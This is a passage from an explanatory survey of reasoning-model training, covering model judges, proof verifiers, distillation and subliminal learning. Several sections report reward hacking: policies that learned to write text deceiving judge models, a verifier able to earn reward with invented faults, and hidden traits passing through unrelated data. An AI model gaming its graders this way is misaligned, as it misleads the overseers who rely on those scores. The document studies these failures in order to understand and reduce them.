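Other researchers have changed how the grader uses the criteria or dropped the list of criteria altogether. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has the judge compare two responses under criteria adapted to them, instead of scoring each response against fixed items. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) warns that models trained on open-ended writing without a good reward tend to produce fluent, low-quality text. It trains a reward model to recognise expert writing, so the experts' finished work sets the standard. This reward stops being useful once the reward model can't tell the experts' text from that of the model being trained, even if a careful reader still could.

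### Judges that reason before grading

A judge model may grade better if it first writes out its reasoning. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained such judges at Meta using outcome reinforcement. To make the judgments checkable, the researchers built pairs of responses with a known winner. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response had the wrong answer. For 17,000 ordinary requests, a model altered the request and answered the altered version, which produced a plausible but worse answer to the original. The judge earned a reward only if it picked the better response in both orders of presentation.

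No person compared responses for this training. The rule for constructing the pairs determined which response counted as better, and it covers some kinds of quality more fully than others. In tests of the 70-billion-parameter judge, accuracy at picking the correct response rose from 65.7 to 72.9 percent, but accuracy at predicting which response people preferred rose only from 65.9 to 66.3 percent. Accuracy on preferences may not have much room to improve, since OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

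Accuracy on fixed pairs is also a poor guide to how reliable a judge remains when a policy trains against it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this using gpt-oss-120b in place of human judgement. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its marks, some with reasoning and some without, and then trained policies against those judges. The two kinds of judge were similarly accurate on fixed examples, but policies trained against the non-reasoning judges soon followed the pattern DeepSeek saw with R1, with marks from the training judge rising and marks from gpt-oss-120b falling.

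Policies trained against the reasoning judges also received high scores from gpt-oss-120b. But when the researchers read the responses, they found that the policies had learned to write text that deceived judge models. One 8-billion-parameter policy beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. The researchers had already added a rule against such deceptive text to their judging prompt.

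A second, stronger judge is therefore a weak safeguard if it can be fooled in the same way as the first. This vulnerability also weakens the evidence from any benchmark scored by a model, including the ones on which R1 improved so much. Reasoning judges also need a lot of compute. In this study, running the judge took as many GPUs as training the policy.

### Proofs in prose

Proofs are an easier case than essays because mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid. A program can check a proof in a formal language such as Lean, but not one in prose. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training. Ten months later, in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to find faults in prose proofs without a reference solution.

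Mathematicians first scored a sample of model-written proofs. A complete, rigorous proof got 1, a proof with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score. Its reward was 1 minus the size of the error in the predicted score, so it could earn the full reward for a bad proof by predicting the right score while inventing the faults. So mathematicians also graded the verifier's critiques, and DeepSeek used those grades to train a meta-verifier that checks whether the faults are real. Including the meta-verifier's score in the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the critiques, as the meta-verifier rated them, from 0.85 to 0.96, without making the predicted scores less accurate.

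DeepSeek then trained a model to write proofs and assess them honestly. Before this training, the model tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. The reward for a properly formatted response is

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m,

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives its own proof, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof and calls it complete gets 0. If it identifies the proof's faults accurately, it gets 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1, so honesty about a failure is worth something but much less than success.

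As the proofs improved, their remaining errors became harder for people to find. DeepSeek therefore had the verifier write many critiques of each proof and the meta-verifier vote on whether each critique was valid. A proof got a low score if enough valid critiques supported that score, and a score of 1 if no critique found a real fault. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced the human graders entirely.

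At test time, the system kept revising a pool of proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or it had completed 16 rounds. Human experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

Repeated checks help with errors that the verifier sometimes detects, but not with kinds of error it can never detect. If each check has a 10 percent chance of catching a flaw, the chance that 64 independent checks all miss it is only about 0.1 percent.

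*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system trained with DeepSeek's reward, without the part for self-assessment. Models wrote and graded the proofs used for supervised fine-tuning. The system took part officially in the 2026 IMO and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Official graders gave it full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its own verifier and a separate jury of models had both estimated about 32 points, giving too much credit on those same two problems. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot in model-based checking.

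The choice of grader also limits smaller projects. *QED-Nano* (2026) trains a small model to write proofs, using a grader with a marking scheme. It reports that the Qwen3 models it considered as graders could not reliably apply all the items in the scheme.

### Whether skill carries over

Developers would need these substitutes less if training on checkable tasks also improved models at other tasks. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* on a 4-billion-parameter base model, using 5,000 prompts and the same algorithm in every run. They varied the prompts and the source of the reward separately. The table gives scores in percent. HumanEval is a programming test, and model judges score the last two columns.

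| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half of each | Checker for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

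Training on mathematics with a checker improved open-ended responses, but much less than training on chat. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, drawn from many fields, still did worse than one trained on chat, scoring only 30.3 percent on AlpacaEval. Some of the gain from mathematics may come from a base model learning to give an orderly answer. R1 had already learned this in its cold start, and reinforcement learning on reasoning problems then had little effect on its open-ended scores.

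More surprisingly, skill carried over well in the other direction. The model trained on chat nearly matched the checker-trained model in mathematics and programming, even though its training used no reference answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness from people's preferences. Checkers are still useful, however. The checker-trained model kept its lead on the AIME, the hardest of these mathematics tests. Each run also lasted only 60 rounds, and DeepSeek's experience with R1 suggests that a checker's biggest advantage appears in longer training, when a policy begins to exploit a reward model.

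Skill does not always carry over between checkable tasks either. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) finds that training on mathematics helps with logic puzzles but often makes programming worse, whereas Yin and colleagues saw programming scores rise by 24 points. Answer format may explain some of the difference. In the 2025 experiments, a base model trained on code did worse on most other tasks, partly because it wrote answers in a format the scoring program could not read.

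Many developers combine the two kinds of reward. In the last row of the table, the combination keeps the checker's results in mathematics and most of the gain in open-ended responses. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which using checkers for closed questions and rubrics for open ones produced better results than using either alone.

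## Training on traces from a stronger model

Checkers, rubrics and reward models can only score text that the model in training has written, so if it never solves a problem, they have no good solution to reinforce. A developer can instead use solutions from a stronger model. In distillation, a teacher model writes traces and a student model learns to reproduce them through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can make a key step more likely even if it was so improbable that the student never wrote it unaided, because the step appears in the training text. The teacher does the job that people did for GSM8K, and it can write hundreds of thousands of solutions.

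### R1's students

DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models, four Qwen models from Alibaba and two Llama models from Meta, on the roughly 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1. It ran no reinforcement learning on them, although *DeepSeek-R1* notes that doing so could improve them substantially. The table gives scores in percent, with one attempt per problem. The second-to-last row shows the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on the R1 examples.

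| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Distillation | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Distillation | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Distillation | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | Distillation | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
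| Llama, 70 billion | Distillation | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1, the teacher | Both | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, which scored 9.3 percent. But it scored only 33.8 percent on GPQA's science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9 percent, probably because those questions depend more on knowledge that a small model lacks.

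After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter model still scored 25.6 points lower on the AIME than the distilled version of the same base model. Reinforcement learning could only select among the model's own solutions, while the distilled version learned from solutions found by a model 20 times larger. The comparison leaves out the one-time cost of training the teacher. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is the economical choice for small models, but that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

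### How few traces are enough

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) greatly improved a model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 traces. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a trace for each. They then removed badly formatted examples and most of the questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They sampled the 1,000 from the remaining examples across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on them took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7 to 50.0 percent.

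A technique called budget forcing raised the score a little further, to 56.7 percent, close to the teacher's 60.0. When the model generates the marker that ends its reasoning, a program removes the marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model has to continue.

Training on all 59,000 traces took 394 GPU-hours and gave a score of 53.3 percent on the AIME, compared with 7 GPU-hours for the selected thousand, which gave 50.0 percent under the same conditions. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the scores differ by one problem, and the researchers' confidence interval for the full set runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better. A thousand traces picked at random gave 36.7 percent, so the small dataset depended on the researchers first generating all 59,000 traces and then choosing among them.

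In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen2.5 model on solutions to 817 problems. They chose the problems from tens of millions by discarding those that existing models solved too easily. The solutions came from official answer keys, human experts and several models, including R1, and the researchers kept correct ones that were well organised and included frequent checks of the work. The fine-tuned model scored 57.1 percent on the AIME and 94.8 percent on MATH-500. Its AIME score before fine-tuning was 16.5 percent in *LIMO* but 26.7 percent in Muennighoff and colleagues' paper, because Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem while Muennighoff and colleagues took one. This gap for the same model is a reason to distrust small differences between the papers' results.

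Both teams think that the model had already learned to reason in pretraining and that the traces only brought the ability out. Ye and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen1.5 on the same 817 examples. This older model has the same number of parameters but was pretrained on less and poorer mathematics and code, and it reached only 10.0 percent on the AIME. The result supports the explanation, though the two Qwen generations also differ in how Alibaba trained them after pretraining. The explanation also fits the weak results of 2021, when OpenAI fine-tuned an earlier model on thousands of human-written solutions.

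### What larger collections add

A thousand traces may be enough to change how a strong 32-billion-parameter model works, but smaller models keep improving with far more. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built a series of public datasets and used them to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
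| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 |

Dataset size explains only part of this improvement. The last step increased the data by a fifth and raised the score on the 2025 AIME by 14.6 points, mostly because the researchers had by then run over 1,000 experiments on how to choose the data. But when they held the method fixed and varied only the amount of data, scores still rose steadily from 316 examples to 31,600.

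OpenThinker3-7B beat DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student model by 15.3 points on the 2025 AIME. Its reported lead on GPQA is 20.5 points, but that is calculated from a score of 33.2 percent for DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek had measured 49.1 percent, which would reduce the lead to under 5 points.

In one experiment comparing teachers, students that learned mathematics from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, averaged 71.6 percent on mathematics tests, compared with 64.8 percent for R1's students, even though QwQ-32B is weaker than R1 on several of the tests. The team also found that it could train on 16 different answers from the teacher to each question, which is an easy way to enlarge a dataset when good questions are scarce.

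A successor project applied the same approach to agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer. An agent's trace contains its reasoning, the commands it gives and the results that come back. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 100,000 such traces from GLM-4.7, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI. The Qwen3 model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 22.8 to 44.8 percent, compared with 40.9 percent for the best earlier model with open data.

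OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the best of the five teachers at the tasks, but its students did worst, averaging 11.9 percent on three benchmarks, against 18.2 percent for GLM-4.7's students. OpenAI hides its models' raw reasoning, so GPT-5.3-Codex's students may have trained on commands without much of the reasoning behind them. A mismatch in style could also lead to low scores.

Raoof and colleagues also combined distillation with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning alone barely helped because the model rarely completed a task. Fine-tuning on 10,000 traces and then running reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks gave an average of 27.9 percent, slightly more than the 27.4 percent from fine-tuning on 100,000 traces.

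### Letting the teacher score the student's own text

During training, a student model that learns by imitation always predicts the next token after text that the teacher wrote. When it works alone, it has to continue its own text, a mismatch that researchers call exposure bias. Suppose that at each token the student has a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing something the teacher would not have written. The chance that it gets through 5,000 tokens without doing so is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent, so nearly every long trace will reach a point unlike anything in the training data. The teacher's traces may show how to recover from the teacher's own mistakes, which are different from the student's.

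On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used for V4, removes the mismatch by training on the student's own text:

1. The student writes a trace.
2. The teacher reads it and computes the probability it would have given to each token at that point.
3. Each token gets a reward, and training makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely.

*KL for a KL* (2026) gives the reward for the token yₜ as

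rₜ = log π_T(yₜ) − log π_S(yₜ),

where π_T is the teacher's probability for the token and π_S the student's, both given everything the student has written so far. Take a student that has reached "23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 =" in the apple problem. It gives "8" a probability of 0.3, and the teacher gives it 0.001. If the student writes "8", the reward is log(0.001/0.3) = −5.7. If it writes "9", to which it gives 0.6 and the teacher 0.99, the reward is +0.5.

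The teacher also scores what the student writes after the "8". A good teacher might favour "wait" over "so the answer is" at that point. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this is how the student learns to recover from its own mistakes. The update can be the same as in GRPO. *Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes a common version that uses this reward as the token's advantage and clips the change in probability.

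The student's average reward is −KL(π_S ‖ π_T), which is at most zero and reaches zero only when the two models agree. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that this measure heavily penalises text to which the teacher assigns low probability but hardly penalises the student for never using some of the teacher's methods. If a teacher solves a problem half the time by algebra and half the time by geometry, the penalty for a student that always copies the algebra is only log 2, or 0.69, compared with 13.8 for a student that always writes a solution to which the teacher gives one chance in a million. The student therefore tends to settle on a few of the teacher's methods. It may also never write the step it most needs to learn, which is a good reason to begin with plain imitation.

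Scoring only the tokens the student wrote gives a noisy signal. Comparing the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary removes that noise but takes a lot of memory on long traces, so some developers compare only the student's most likely tokens. Generating new text throughout training also takes time. *DistillLens* (2026) reports that on-policy methods outperform imitation but usually train more slowly.

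A developer needs the teacher's probabilities for all this, and usually needs the teacher's parameters to get them. Plain imitation requires only the text of the teacher's answers, which anyone who can use a chatbot can collect.

### Hidden traces and disputes over copying

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *O1 Replication Journey*, within eleven weeks of the release of o1-preview. The Chinese team fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on tens of thousands of long solutions from OpenAI's o1 models. The fine-tuned model solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, while o1-preview solved 12 and the smaller o1-mini solved 21. A lead of one problem means little, but the team matched o1-preview without a new method or reinforcement learning. OpenAI was already hiding o1's raw traces, so the team had to prompt o1 carefully to write out long reasoning in its visible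 answers.

Huang and colleagues published the result partly as a warning. They suspected that other groups were doing the same without admitting it. They argued that a field stops inventing if it relies on copying, and that a student model is limited by its teacher. That limit applies to a student that only imitates, but it is less firm for one that is then trained with reinforcement learning, as the 8-billion-parameter agent was.

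When OpenAI announced o1, it gave three reasons for hiding the model's traces: the user's experience, competitive advantage, and the wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable. Only competitive advantage relates to distillation. Hiding the traces made copying harder but could not prevent it, since even a summary or a full answer is useful training text. Other developers let users see long traces from Gemini, QwQ and R1, and Guha and colleagues credit these models for the wave of open distillation projects.

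OpenAI's terms of use also restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Huang and colleagues cited OpenAI's terms as the reason they would not fully disclose their distillation work. Breaking such terms does not necessarily break the law, and distillation itself is legal and common in many countries.

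In 2026 the disagreement became a dispute between governments. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. A former Alibaba engineer said it appealed to companies short of computing power because they could pay for one expensive answer and train on it many times. In July, US officials told Chinese regulators that some of this collection of model outputs could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

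How much distillation has helped is also in dispute. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The published experiments are consistent with both views. Training on a thousand traces can greatly raise a model's scores, but only if the model is already well pretrained, and distillation does not reduce the cost of that pretraining.

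Countermeasures against distillation are starting to have an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. A US rule that took effect on 19 November, restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, could push the release into 2027. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, expects a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power. Because Moonshot's forecast concerns chips and the accounts of Z.AI's delay are anonymous, it is hard to tell how much the safeguards alone have slowed Chinese developers.

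### Distillation nobody planned

A developer can also train on output from another company's model by accident, because people post chatbot answers on websites that end up in pretraining data. DeepSeek's web data contained OpenAI answers, for example, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

The presence of model-written answers in pretraining data complicates any claim that a model learned to reason on its own. DeepSeek's experiment on a Qwen model released before o1 shows that reinforcement learning can work without traces from reasoning models in the pretraining data. But ordinary step-by-step answers from earlier models such as GPT-4, which were widespread on the web by then, may still have helped. The same doubt applies to s1 and LIMO, because their results depend on what Qwen2.5 had already learned. A company's safeguards on its own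 service cannot prevent others from training on answers that its users have already published.

### What else the student learns

Teacher models make mistakes, and the student trains on them. An automatic grader judged only 53.6 percent of s1's 1,000 traces correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the incorrect ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. The later s1.1 models were trained on R1's traces instead, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* records, and 63.0 percent of those were correct.

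Guha and colleagues tested directly whether training on wrong answers harms the student model. They generated twice as many mathematics answers as they needed and kept half, either at random or by having a GPT model pick out correct ones. Students trained on the random half did better, averaging 64.8 percent on mathematics compared with 61.4 percent for those trained on the filtered half. A filter for correctness tends to discard hard problems, and losing these may do more harm than the errors. Extending the result to facts would be rash, since a student cannot check a wrong date by working it out again.

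Style carries over very easily. After training on 817 examples, LIMO's model stopped mid-solution to check whether 24 minutes was really 0.4 hours. Other habits carry over too. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a general Qwen model on about 5,000 of o1's solutions and their Chinese translations, then tested it on tasks unrelated to mathematics. Its score for resisting a user's false suggestions rose from 89.7 to 92.7 percent, but its score on a test of general facts fell from 69.1 to 62.7, and on one of three safety tests it fell from 92.0 to 86.5.

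In those cases a reader could at least look for the cause in the training text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can also pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they instructed a teacher to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes took on the obsession. In the best-known case, a small GPT-4.1 model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before fine-tuning and about 60 percent afterwards.

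The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Another group later found it in Google's Gemma. Cloud and colleagues did not see it when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers contain no hidden message that any model could decode. Instructing or training the teacher shifts its outputs slightly in every context, and a student with nearly the same parameters can best reproduce those shifts by changing in the same way as its teacher.

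*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes how general this effect is. The paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the network and trains a small set of added parameters. Its evidence comes from open models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the paper is right, developers who update all of a model's parameters, as Ye and colleagues and Raoof and colleagues did, have less reason to worry about the effect.

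If traits pass in this way only between models that share a base model, DeepSeek's six students should not have picked up R1's unrelated traits, because they were Qwen and Llama models. R1 itself could have picked up such traits from R1-Zero, because it learned from R1-Zero's traces and DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. Any developer who fine-tunes a model on its own filtered solutions runs the same risk, and a filter that checks only the answers would not catch such a trait.

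## Human-written and model-written traces compared

Distillation replaced human-written solutions with a stronger model's traces, which are cheaper to collect. It is less clear whether they are also better to learn from. Early comparisons gave mixed results. In DeepMind's 2022 study of GSM8K, training on human-written solutions led to slightly more correct answers than training on the model's own solutions, while Singh and colleagues found a year later that PaLM 2 learned more from its own solutions than from human-written ones. Both studies used short solutions. The gap is much wider when the model-written text is a long trace from a reasoning model.

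In an early study, *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021), Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare explanations written by GPT-3 with explanations written by humans. GPT-3 explained the answers to questions after being given the correct answers, and the human explanations came from three existing datasets. On the weakest dataset, where many of the human explanations were ungrammatical, workers preferred GPT-3's in 45 percent of cases and the human ones in 20 percent. On the other two they preferred the human ones, by 53 to 34 percent and 64 to 25 percent. The researchers then wrote 115 careful explanations of their own to use as examples in GPT-3's prompts. With these examples, GPT-3's explanations were preferred by 79 to 7 percent on the weakest dataset, tied with the human ones on the second, and were less popular on the third,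 by 41 to 50 percent.

However, readers' preferences poorly predict which traces a model learns most from. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on R1's traces raised accuracy the most, although people rated those traces the hardest to follow.

### The NVIDIA experiment

The most direct test comes from NVIDIA. For *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to solve 50 competition problems from an online forum. The volunteers were former competitive problem solvers, now students, professors and engineers. The team told them to write down their thinking in great detail and not to copy the style of models such as R1.

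The team used QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ-32B, to generate 512 traces for each of the same problems. It kept one correct trace of roughly 3,000 tokens per problem. It then fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each set of solutions and tested the resulting models on 256 problems from two American high-school competitions. The table gives the average score over 64 attempts and the score of a majority vote among them, in percent.

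| Training data | Examples | Average tokens | One attempt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ traces | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3 | 33.6 |
| Human solutions, first version | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| Human solutions, second version | 50 | 2,840 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Human solutions, third version | 50 | 3,088 | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| Human solutions, fourth version | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| Fourth version, edited by a model | 50 | 2,591 | 7.8 | 18.0 |
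| Fourth version, edited by a model with examples | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0 | 15.6 |
| Solutions from a non-reasoning model | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.5 | 14.5 |

Training on only 20 QwQ traces was enough to reach 17.1 percent. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a mathematics model more than twice as large that does not write long traces, scored 11.7 percent.

The last row shows that solutions are not effective training data just because a model wrote them. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote those solutions with 20 QwQ traces in its prompt, and training on nearly 5,000 of them helped less than training on 20 traces from QwQ. The team also had the model revise its solutions to include self-checks, or a mistake and its correction. Scores stayed between 11 and 12.4 percent, apparently because the added checks were superficial.

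### Solutions written after the fact

Du and colleagues revised the human solutions three times. The second version had labelled phases, with headings such as "But wait..." where the solver had hit an obstacle. The third added simplified special cases, a technique teachers use with students. By the fourth, the team had noticed that models and people present their reasoning in a different order. A model might find that angle A equals angle B, then that B equals C, and only then conclude that the triangle is equilateral. People usually write up a solution after finding it, so they often state the conclusion first and then support it. DeepSeek had made a related argument for skipping human examples, that they leave out reflection and checking.

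The order matters because a model writes from left to right. If a solution to the apple problem begins "There are 9 apples left, because 23 − 20 + 6 = 9", fine-tuning on it trains the model to write "9" before doing the arithmetic, which amounts to guessing.

The fourth version put the steps in the order a solver might discover them, but the score hardly changed. Either the diagnosis is wrong or rearranging a finished solution does not restore what is missing from it. The second explanation seems more likely, because a writer who already knows the answer doesn't need to search for it, even if they can write as though they were searching.

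An experiment that used only model-written traces supports this. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct QwQ traces, each with exploratory thinking followed by a clean step-by-step solution. Trained on the full traces, the model averaged 66.3 percent on four mathematics tests. Trained on the clean solutions alone, it averaged 49.5 percent, below the 56.7 percent it had scored before fine-tuning. QwQ wrote both versions, and the problems and answers were the same, so the loss must come from removing the exploratory thinking.

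### How far the result reaches

The gap between 19.3 and 5.5 percent is too large to come from the chance selection of test problems, but the training settings may have widened it. Du and colleagues tried several settings on the QwQ traces and used the best ones for every dataset. The QwQ traces gave only 6.5 percent at a learning rate ten times higher and 8.5 percent at one ten times lower. They report no such search for the volunteers' solutions, which might have done better at another rate.

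It is also unclear whether the human solutions did harm or had no effect, because the paper has no score for the base model without training or examples. The base model scored 5.4 percent with 20 QwQ traces in its prompt and no training, about the same as after fine-tuning on the first human version.

The human-written solutions in the comparison came from one group of volunteers and covered 50 problems. Each volunteer wrote in their own way, and Du and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency made the solutions harder to learn from. That could explain why editing by a model helped, since it made the style more uniform. A single skilled writer, or several hundred solutions, might have given a different result.

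The result for model-written traces depends on one base model, which has 32 billion parameters. The same QwQ traces left a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model below the 72-billion-parameter comparison model and brought a 14-billion-parameter one only slightly above it. Fifty traces therefore seem to bring out something the 32-billion-parameter model had already learned, as LIMO's traces did. Alibaba made both that model and QwQ, and pretraining data now often contain model-written text, so the model may have learned QwQ's way of writing before it was trained on the traces.

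Length explains little of the gap. The volunteers' solutions were somewhat shorter than the QwQ traces, but when Du and colleagues trained the model on QwQ traces averaging 2,421 tokens, shorter than any unedited human version, it still scored 19.7 percent. With traces of about 6,000 tokens, it scored 23.3 percent.

### Structure and correctness

In the NVIDIA experiment, as in Guha and colleagues' experiments, correct final answers mattered little. Training on fifty QwQ traces with wrong answers gave 21.2 percent, slightly more than training on the correct ones. Li and colleagues went further and damaged their traces in various ways before training on them.

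| Traces used for training | Average score (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct traces, unchanged | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70 percent of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All thinking steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

False statements like "1 + 1 = 3" in the training traces reduced the model's accuracy far less than steps in the wrong order did. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. However, a model can learn to use words that signal reflection without learning that structure. After training on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted, the model used such words 45 times as often, but its accuracy was lower than before the training.

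Errors in traces can have more than a "little effect", as the collapse with fully random digits suggests. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on mixes of correct traces and traces that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. On 500 MATH problems, it scored 23 percent after training on only correct traces, 18 percent when a quarter were thoroughly flawed, 14 percent when half were, and 8 percent when all were. Traces that end in a wrong answer are usually much less flawed than these. The researchers read ten such traces from one model and found only minor problems in six. A student model can apparently learn from sound reasoning that contains slips, but it also learns bad reasoning if it sees enough of it.

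The structure of the traces also seems to affect how much a model gains from later reinforcement learning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) describes models that gained little from reinforcement learning until the researchers fine-tuned them on a few examples of checking, backtracking and similar habits. Examples with wrong solutions worked too. The training data came from Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, and the researchers acknowledge that the result may not generalize.

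### Familiarity

A second explanation for the gap is that model-written text is closer to what the student would have written anyway. The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to a token:

surprisal = −log p

If the student model assigns "3" a probability of 0.2 after "23 − 20 =", the surprisal is 1.61. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprisal. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) found that the student models assigned much lower perplexity to answers from GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and two smaller models than to human-written answers. Training on GPT-4's and Claude's answers also improved the students more than training on the human ones.

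In a comparison by Chandra and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B reached 17 percent on MATH after training on the dataset's human solutions and 23 percent after training on correct solutions from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. It still reached 19 percent when the larger model's solutions all ended in wrong answers. At the start of training, the average surprisal was 0.86 for the human solutions and 0.57 for the correct model-written ones, equivalent to typical token probabilities of about 0.42 and 0.57. Training on the wrong solutions beat training on the human ones by only about ten problems, and the researchers counted each model's best score at any point in training. But the pattern also appeared on GSM8K, where the gains were larger, and in programming.

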